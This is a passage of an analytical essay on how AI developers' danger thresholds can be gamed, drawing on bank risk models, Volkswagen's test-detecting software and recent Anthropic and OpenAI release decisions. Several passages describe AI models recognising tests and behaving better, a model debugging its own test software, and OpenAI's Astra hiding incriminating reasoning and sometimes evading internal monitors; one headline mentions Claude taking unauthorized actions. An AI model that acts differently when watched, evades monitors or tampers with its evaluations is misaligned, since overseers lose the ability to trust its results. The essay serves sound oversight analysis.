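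Developers can already measure some of the other inputs, such as how often two safeguards fail together. If a filter lets through 5% of attempts to misuse a model, and the monitoring of customer accounts misses 10% of attackers, an attacker gets past both 0.5% of the time, provided the two failures are independent. If every technique that fools the filter also fools the monitoring, the figure is 5%, ten times as high. Nuclear engineers use the term common-cause failure when one event defeats two safeguards, as when a flood disables both a pump and its backup. A developer can measure how often its own safeguards fail together by running the same few thousand attacks against both and counting how many get past both.

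## How fixed criteria are gamed by the party being assessed

The 21 factors in Burgess's parole study mostly concerned a prisoner's past, so he could do little to improve his score. An AI developer has far more influence over its results. It knows the capability threshold and has usually written it, it runs most of the tests on its own model, and it makes money if the model passes. A threshold that used to separate dangerous models from harmless ones well may do so poorly once developers work toward a passing result.

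The problem is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control, though people usually quote a later version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes four ways this can happen, drawn from Manheim and Garrabrant (2019). The measure may differ from the goal, the link between them may break down at extreme values, changing the measure may not change the goal, or somebody may deliberately game the measure. Only the last requires bad faith. A developer that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest danger score will tend to pick a version whose low score was partly luck, even if everyone involved is honest.

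### The price of a better score

Children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school used this fact to choose its pupils, parents could buy books without reading them, and the number of books would soon predict very little. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule, and the Contestant may alter their own features before the Jury applies it. They do so only if passing is worth more to them than the effort and expense of the change. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant correctly according to their original features.

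Suppose an assessor scores AI models for danger from 0 to 100, and models with a true score of 50 or more are too dangerous to release. A model passes if its measured score is under 50. Passing is worth 20 to the developer, and each point shaved off the score, without making the model any safer, costs 2. The developer will therefore pay to shave off up to 10 points:

*highest true score that can pass = limit + (value of passing ÷ cost per point) = 50 + 20/2 = 60*

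The assessor can respond by tightening the limit to 40. The table shows what happens to four models.

| True score | Safe to release? | Limit of 50 | Limit of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Yes | Passes at no cost | Passes at no cost |
| 45 | Yes | Passes at no cost | Passes, but the developer spends about 10 |
| 55 | No | Passes after the developer spends about 10 | Fails, because passing would cost about 30 |
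| 65 | No | Fails, because passing would cost about 30 | Fails, because passing would cost about 50 |

The tighter limit gives the right verdict on all four models. But developers of safe models that score between 40 and 50 now have to pay up to 20 each to game the test, which doesn't make anyone safer. A developer that refuses can't release a safe model that scores 45.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the expected cost of passing for those who deserve to pass. It proves that, for a broad class of costs, an assessor who becomes more accurate by tightening the limit against gaming always increases this burden, and it shows that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. For example, if each point costs a small company 4 instead of 2, it can lower its score by only 5 points. With a limit of 40, its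 safe models that score between 45 and 50 would then fail, while a larger rival's would pass.

The assessor also has to know how much passing is worth to the developer. If it were worth 60, the limit would have to be 20. If it were worth more than 100, even a limit of zero would let some dangerous models through. A leading AI model can earn billions of dollars, while running a weaker test costs almost nothing, so a developer willing to game its tests might well be in the second case. Making gaming expensive would then be more useful than continuing to lower the limit.

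Mathematicians have looked for rules that take gaming into account from the start. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to construct a nearly optimal rule when the costs of gaming have a fairly simple form. For costs in general, they showed that the problem is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) gives evidence that it is hard even to find a rule that no small change would improve. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, describe a manipulation-proof method of prediction for some kinds of cost, but it requires knowing those costs. In practice, an assessor should give little weight to anything that is easy to fake, as Milli and colleagues suggest for the number of "likes" on a social media page.

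### Banks and their own risk models

Banks must hold capital, shareholders' money that can absorb losses, against their loans. From 2007, the international Basel II rules let large German banks use their own models to work out how much they needed. A loan needed more capital if the bank reported a higher probability that the borrower would default within a year. Supervisors approved the models in stages, so for several years the risk reported by the same bank determined the capital needed for some of its loans but not for others. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared the two groups of loans at 45 banks from 2008 to 2012.

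| Did the reported risk determine the capital? | Average reported risk of default | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| No | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The banks understated the risk by about a third when a low figure reduced the capital they had to hold, and overstated it when the figure had no effect on their capital. The two groups of loans might have involved different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared what different banks reported about the same firm in the same year. The reported risk was 22% to 29% lower where it affected capital. The researchers estimate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the rules had used actual default rates.

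The banks appear to have known which loans were riskier, because they charged an average of 8.8% on loans whose reported risk affected how much capital they had to hold and 7.9% on the others. Banks with less capital to spare reported lower risks, and the gap between capital and losses was wider under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

Behn and colleagues stress that they are not describing outright fraud. The reported risk of existing loans did not change significantly when they moved to the new system, so the banks don't seem to have simply lowered their figures. But the models underestimated defaults more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before, and the gap was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009. The reform seems to have changed how banks lent and how well their models worked.

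The models used to set capital requirements also ranked borrowers by default risk more accurately than the models still awaiting approval. A supervisor who checked only the ranking would have been reassured, even though the risk estimates were too low.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Volkswagen deliberately gamed emissions tests. The case covered about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Their software detected official emissions tests and turned the emissions controls fully on only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felony counts and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

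The limit on nitrogen oxides was precise, and two inspectors with the same equipment would have agreed that the cars met it. The rule failed because the cars' software could tell a test from ordinary driving. AI models can also sometimes recognize a test and behave differently.

### Precise rules and broad standards

A government can set a speed limit of 60 miles an hour or forbid driving at an unreasonable speed. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, calls the first a rule, because lawmakers decide what it requires before anybody drives, and the second a standard, because a court decides afterwards. The rule prohibits driving at 65 on an empty road but permits 58 in thick fog. A standard can avoid both mistakes, but drivers have to guess what a court will decide.

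Kaplow compares rules and standards largely by how much work it takes to determine the right behavior and when that work is done. Careful research into a speed limit is worthwhile because millions of drivers will follow it. A threshold for AI models applies to only a handful of major releases a year, which weakens this argument for precision. A vague standard is also harder for a developer to game.

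A standard for driving works because a court independent of the driver applies it. Anthropic's requirement of a "strong argument" is also a standard, but Anthropic decides whether it has met it. A developer that wanted to release a dangerous model under such a policy wouldn't have to game a test, because it could accept a weak argument.

### What an AI developer can choose

The clearest recent case of gaming in AI concerns how capable a model is, rather than how dangerous. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between anonymous models. It found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the same ranking, but Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann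 LeCun, later acknowledged problems with the company's published results. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

A developer could use the same trick to make a model look safe. Suppose it tests 27 equally dangerous versions, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 5 points. The lowest score will on average be about 10 points below the true one, which is enough to get a model with a true score of 59 under a limit of 50 without altering the model or falsifying any result.

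The developer also decides how hard to try to draw out a model's abilities. A model with a 20% chance of solving each of a set of hacking tasks per attempt will solve about 20% of them with one attempt each, and about 89% with ten independent attempts each. Anthropic found that some of its tests in 2024 lacked basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts. The company disclosed the lapse itself, which suggests it wasn't trying to game its tests. But an outsider who sees only a low score can't tell whether the model was weak or the testers made little effort.

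Developers also choose the tests and the pass marks. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI (2025), published a risk framework with quantitative thresholds in August of that year. One condition for release was that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". A lenient pass mark on a test of doubtful relevance is a poor safeguard, but a company that sets one openly isn't necessarily gaming the criteria. xAI (2026) issued a newer framework in June.

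xAI had already released Grok 4 by July 2025, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's framework and its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) are both dated August 20, so readers cannot check whether xAI chose the pass mark before or after it knew Grok 4's score.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having High cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model. Experts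 raised doubts about the same kind of safeguard again in July, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI interpreted one part of its framework strictly and another leniently for the same model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex* report acknowledges that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High level, so a company trying to avoid its own rules could have rated it lower. The allegation doesn't prove gaming, but OpenAI clarified the ambiguous wording at the worst time, when the answer affected a launch.

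Anthropic's many policy changes look more like ordinary revision than gaming, since it published them and gave reasons. A good test for gaming is whether the developer knew how its model would score when it changed the criterion, and whether the model would have failed without the change. Meta's conduct was gaming by that test, but none of these disputes about safety thresholds has produced comparable proof. The lack of proof is only mildly reassuring, because nobody has records for AI like those Behn and colleagues used to expose the banks' underreporting. They had nearly 300,000 loan records and knew which borrowers had defaulted.

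### Is discretion harder to game?

A delegate who can consider anything is harder to game than a published limit. Parents can't prepare for an admissions officer who might look at the books, ask the child about them, or ignore them. Similarly, a delegate who finds a low danger score suspicious can ask how many versions the staff tested and how many attempts they allowed.

However, a delegate depends on other people for evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of looking safe on any one test, independently of the others. If the company names three tests in advance, the model will look safe on all three less than 3% of the time. If staff instead run ten tests and show the delegate only the three most reassuring results, all three will look safe about 62% of the time. A sensible delegate who doesn't know about the other seven tests will be misled. A rule that fixes the tests in advance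 and requires staff to report every result would prevent this.

Discretion also leaves room for persuasion. Colleagues who have worked on a model for months can argue that an alarming result was a fluke, and a delegate who disagrees may be delaying a product that the company badly needs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" on safety. People who run fixed tests face the same pressure, but to give in to it they have to do something specific, such as leaving out a test, that somebody else might later discover. A delegate who approves a doubtful model under pressure may leave no evidence of having given in, and may not even realize they did.

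It also matters who has the discretion. The German banks' figures were least reliable where the banks had the most freedom to choose their own inputs. An independent assessor's freedom to try an unexpected test has the opposite effect, because it makes gaming harder. A delegate employed by the developer is somewhere in between, because they may want accurate answers but work for the company that gains from a release.

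### Making gaming harder

#### Secret and changing tests

Keeping test questions secret stops a developer from training a model on them, but Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out a rule from its verdicts. Suppose an assessor sets a secret limit between 0 and 100, and a developer can measure the scores of its own versions of a model. The developer can find the limit to within one point in seven tries by submitting versions that halve the remaining range each time. Three tries would narrow it only to a range of 12.5 points.

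Singh and colleagues recommend limiting how many versions a company can test privately, for example to three at a time, and forbidding companies to withdraw scores. For danger tests, the ban on withdrawing scores is probably more valuable than the limit, because it would expose a developer that tested 27 versions and reported the lowest result.

Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks but makes it harder to compare a new model with an old one. Secrecy can also hide evaluators' mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on evaluators who conceal some or all of their methods. Evaluators could reduce those risks by publishing questions they no longer use.

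#### Outside testers

Carmakers certify to the EPA that their vehicles meet the standards, and regulators discovered Volkswagen's software only after independent analysis, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. A week after accusing the company, the EPA announced that it would screen for such software. Outside testers of AI models could likewise use prompts and tasks that the developer doesn't expect.

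In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. This should make selective reporting much harder. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. But the German banks underreported their risks even though supervisors had approved their models for calculating capital. Evaluators therefore need to run their own tests as well as inspect the company's.

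#### Several measures

If the model in the worked example had to pass three separate tests, each with a limit of 50 and a cost of 2 per point, the developer would have to spread its 10 points of shaving across all three. A model with the same true score on every test could then pass with a score of up to about 53, instead of 60. The extra tests help only if each has to be gamed in a different way. If the developer can lower all three scores by making little effort to draw out the model's abilities, two of the tests add almost no protection. Extra tests also produce more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 5% of safe models, independently of the others, the three together will flag about 14% of them.

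#### Checking afterwards

A penalty can deter gaming even if regulators catch only some of it. In the worked example, if they caught one gamer in four and fined it 80, the expected fine would be 20, which equals the value of passing. Fortune reports that California already bans large AI developers from making misleading statements about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. It is hard to prove that an argument was too weak, so penalties will work best if developers must state their tests and pass marks precisely in advance.

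Reviewers can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a danger score was too low, but they can repeat the test. Developers could keep a copy of every model they release, and a few months later outside testers could pick some at random and test them again with new questions and as many attempts as they liked. Suppose ten retested models scored an average of 8 points higher than the developers had reported. Some of that gap might come from better testing methods, so the testers should also retest a few models using the developers' original methods. If those scores were also higher than the reported ones, the developers had probably been choosing which results to report.

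## How recent AI release decisions were made

Retesting a model can show whether its developer reported danger scores honestly, but not whether the people who read those scores drew sensible conclusions. Judging their conclusions means knowing what the policy required, what evidence they had and how they used it. Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough to reconstruct this for four decisions between May 2025 and November 2026, although nearly all of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

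### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy called for the third level of safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. To release a model without those safeguards, the company had to argue that the model was far enough from this threshold. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Opus 4 was the first model to trigger the third level, after evaluators found that it might be able to help novices build bioweapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that it had. The policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the company released the model with the stronger safeguards.

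Anthropic used its discretion cautiously in this case, although a strict reading of the policy would have led to the same result. The policy set no score at which the argument failed, so Anthropic could have declared its argument good enough and launched without the extra safeguards. Outsiders would have struggled to prove it wrong.

However, the third level had just become easier to meet, because Anthropic had stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders that month. Obsolete accused the company of backing away from its commitments just before it announced the model. The timing looks bad, since Anthropic may already have known that Opus 4 would need the third level. But the change affected how well the company had to protect the model from theft, not how dangerous it judged the model to be.

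Opus 4's record in use can't show whether the model needed the safeguards, but Anthropic could have made its judgment easier to check by predicting the result of a laboratory trial. For example, it could have given a 30% chance that the model would at least double novices' success rate. A trial that finished a year later would have been too late to inform the decision about Opus 4, but it would have shown how well the forecasters understood the danger.

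### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

The next decision concerned a different threshold, for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write a report on the risk of sabotage, meaning harm the model might cause through its own actions rather than by helping a criminal.

The automated tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company had not allowed enough time for testing, though he would probably have accepted the release after proper testing. He cites the analyst Peter Wildeford, who found the case for placing the model below the threshold flimsy. Wildeford pointed out that Anthropic, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. A model with hidden aims could use that opportunity to interfere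 with its results, which is a good reason not to allow the practice, even if Opus 4.6 did nothing wrong.

The model may also have behaved better because it detected that some of the tests were tests. According to Zvi, when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this detection, the model became modestly more likely to cooperate with harmful instructions. Ordinary tests may therefore have made it look slightly safer than it would be in use. But checking for a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would behave just as safely with real customers.

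*When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the system card, notes that the model had reached the ceiling of all the current cyber tests and that Anthropic's policy defined no formal cyber threshold at any level. Any decision Anthropic made about the danger from hacking therefore rested on discretion alone.

Anthropic judged the model to be below the research threshold and released it. It also wrote the sabotage report that the policy would have required above the threshold, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments". Anthropic concluded in the report that the risk was "very low but not negligible". This was a sensible way to handle an unclear threshold. If writing a report is much less of a problem than wrongly skipping one, a company should write it whenever it is in doubt, and then it matters less whether the model has crossed the threshold.

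A strict rule would probably have reached the same verdict on the threshold. By the standard Anthropic set for Opus 4.5's survey, Opus 4.6 would have passed on the first set of answers. Only five of the 16 people, fewer than half, gave worrying answers, and median productivity had doubled rather than tripled. Anthropic therefore didn't need to question the five again to reach that verdict.

In August, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The new estimate covered more capable models, so the increase doesn't show that the February estimate was wrong. The survey question was easier to score than these estimates because it asked what three months of better tools could achieve. Anthropic could have asked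 respondents for percentages, paid a small team to build those tools, and checked in May whether the resulting system could replace an entry-level researcher.

### OpenAI's Astra, August to September 2026

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity if it could find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. A Critical model needed stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

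| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Announces that it can't rule out the Critical level, and pauses work on Astra that doesn't meet new security requirements |
| August 18 | Reports that its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| August 28 | Restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| September 1 | Declares that Astra has reached the Critical level and that its safeguards are sufficient |
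| September 3 | Releases Astra, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities |
| September 9 | Revises the alignment section of the system card |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the first conclusion was based on a few days of tests and on experts' assessments. The company then ran the harder tests, in which Astra broke into a well-protected browser and operating system. In its August 7 and September 1 announcements, OpenAI wrote only that "we" had reached these conclusions. It did not mention who took part or whether anyone disagreed.

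If the rule had applied only to models that had definitely reached the Critical level, OpenAI could have carried on as before until September 1. It instead treated its uncertainty as a reason to act, and 25 days later it decided that the model had reached that level. This is one of the few judgments about a frontier model that anyone has been able to check within weeks. The check is imperfect because the same company made both judgments, though working attacks on real software are much harder to explain away than survey answers. If OpenAI's assessors had each written down a probability on August 7, the company would now know which of them had underestimated the risk.

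Companies reacted differently that summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI and Anthropic had different models and policies, so both could have been right.

#### The decision to release

The framework gave less guidance on when to release Astra. OpenAI believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but this standard contains no number, so it could not be applied by calculation. OpenAI used its discretion to release the model but restrict its advanced hacking abilities, which went first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

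Some of the evidence for releasing Astra is hard to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor, Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when researchers told it to try. If the monitors had caught 80% of Sol's misbehavior and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would have received half as many flags even if the two models misbehaved equally often. The real drop in detection was probably smaller, since the monitors check a model's actions as well as its reasoning, but we can't determine from the flags alone how much of the improvement was real.

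OpenAI's later corrections support the same conclusion. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It would have been better to include that warning in the original version, because the delegate needed it before the release.

OpenAI published no forecast of how much misuse would follow, which makes the release much harder to score than the judgment of August 7. It did warn that its safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI could count those mistaken blocks and compare them with the attacks it caught.

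### Anthropic's pause, November 2026

On November 30, Amodei announced several delays, which news reports partly conflated. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) make clear that the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first stage of building a model. The pause on general release is a separate decision, which *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports.

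| What Anthropic delayed | Its stated reason |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | The classifiers that detect misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | It needed more testing and stronger monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model, from November until at least January | Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment |

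The policy didn't clearly require any of this. Anthropic had promised to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay. He said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Discretion therefore led to a more cautious decision again.

As Amodei words them, the criteria for ending the delays are too vague for an outsider to tell when they have been met. The release pause lasts until the misuse classifiers improve enough, and Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. If the company had instead required its classifiers to catch 99% of a fixed set of 2,000 misuse attempts, and they had caught 1,940, everyone could see that they were 40 short and could check the count again before the next launch.

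Anthropic has used exit conditions before, at least internally. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) adds that by November the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. These moves are better evidence of a serious effort than a promise to be careful would be, though they don't show whether the effort will succeed.

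Ortutay reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have the year before. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The delay may have had little to do with the rise, since rumors of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, but it did not cause an immediate collapse in the share price.

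### Staff who think the models are unsafe

The official verdicts leave out a good deal of disagreement within Anthropic and OpenAI. Six days before Amodei's essay appeared, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources.

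After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September, Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that works on overseeing models, posted a response in a personal capacity. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems (Fortune, 2026). If Marks is right about seniority, we can't dismiss the worry as coming from people who haven't seen the evidence. But this is one manager's impression, and senior staff could also be more worried because they have spent longer among worried colleagues.

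Two dozen sources are enough to show that the disagreement is real, but not how common it is. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones, and the sources may not all have had the same model or danger in mind.

The companies' public positions address only part of the concern. Amodei wrote that he believes "it is possible to build AI safely", and that Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing this. He considers a complete halt to development infeasible and undesirable. In September, OpenAI wrote that companies need to be willing to slow down when their protections are insufficient. Staff and executives could agree with all of this and still disagree about whether a particular model's protections are sufficient.

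Worried staff and their managers may also be answering different questions. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports that Anthropic at first considered a Mythos-class model too dangerous to release, then offered one to the public in June. The public version had new safeguards, so an employee who called the model unsafe in April could have been right about the earlier version even if the released one was safe. In August, however, Anthropic had no plan to release Model 2, a stronger internal model, so worried staff and their managers reached the same practical conclusion.

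Companies could learn more from worried staff by asking everyone who has worked on a model to estimate anonymously the probability of a specified harm, first with the planned safeguards and then without them. If most people gave a low probability with safeguards, but a few who had tested the safeguards gave a high one, the delegate would know to talk to the testers before the release.

### What four cases cannot show

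In at least three of the four decisions, the company used its discretion to be more careful than a lenient reading of its rules required. We can infer little about release decisions in general from four cases. If companies used discretion this way in only half of all such decisions, a random sample of four would still include three or more cautious ones 31% of the time.

The four cases are not a random sample either. Companies have good reason to announce that they delayed a model, but may leave no public record when they explain away an alarming test. The cases also come from only two companies, both of which publish a lot about safety. The overall picture would be less flattering if it included the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI read its framework in the way that allowed an immediate launch.

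"More careful" also means only more careful than the company's own policy required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's highest standards "woefully inadequate" for a company racing to build superintelligence. On that view, a developer could use its discretion cautiously every time and still take far too much risk. The four cases can't settle this, because none of them shows how likely a catastrophe was.

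### What each view would change

People who favor mechanical rules would start by replacing words such as "sufficient" with tests and pass marks. For Astra, OpenAI could have decided in advance how many successful attacks on protected systems would count as Critical, and how many jailbreaks found by outside testers would require it to postpone the launch. Anthropic could publish the standard its classifiers must meet before January and let someone else run the test.

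Amodei's proposals for legislation would give such rules legal force. Ortutay reports that they include "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". Amodei also proposes blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements. Anthropic dropped a similar trigger from its own policy in February. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A law binding every American developer would remove much of that objection, though foreign competitors could still pull ahead. Such a law would not make it easier to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

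According to Johnson, Amodei also suggests that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is warranted. Its officials would be using discretion, but they wouldn't profit from the release.

Defenders of expert discretion would be more interested in giving the judges better experience, and Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies could help. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic made its own commitment in September. It has since brought in METR, the biological risk group SecureBio, and the consulting firm Accenture. Amodei notes that a White House accord has encouraged similar steps across the industry. An evaluator with access to three companies that each made six major releases a year could follow 18 decisions annually, three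 times as many as a delegate at one of them. The evaluator could also see the models that companies withheld and the tests that staff left out of the final report.

Evaluators who stay at one company for years may come to share its assumptions, so it would make sense to rotate them. As Ortutay describes the proposal, they would use their access to assess a company's safety practices independently, but the company would still make the release decision unless a law provided otherwise.

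Supporters of structured judgment would change what happens before the final meeting. For Opus 4.6, they would have questioned all 16 employees again or none. For Astra, they would have had the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and an outside evaluator each write down an estimate of the chance of a specified harm before seeing anyone else's. They would also have recorded the reasons for any large differences and a few forecasts whose outcomes would soon be known.

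An embedded evaluator would be well placed to keep these sealed estimates and open them once the results were in, because the company could not then quietly discard the inaccurate ones. OpenAI released Astra two days after declaring it Critical. An outsider who first heard of the decision on September 1 would have had very little time to assess it, while an evaluator working inside the company since August 7 would have had almost four weeks.
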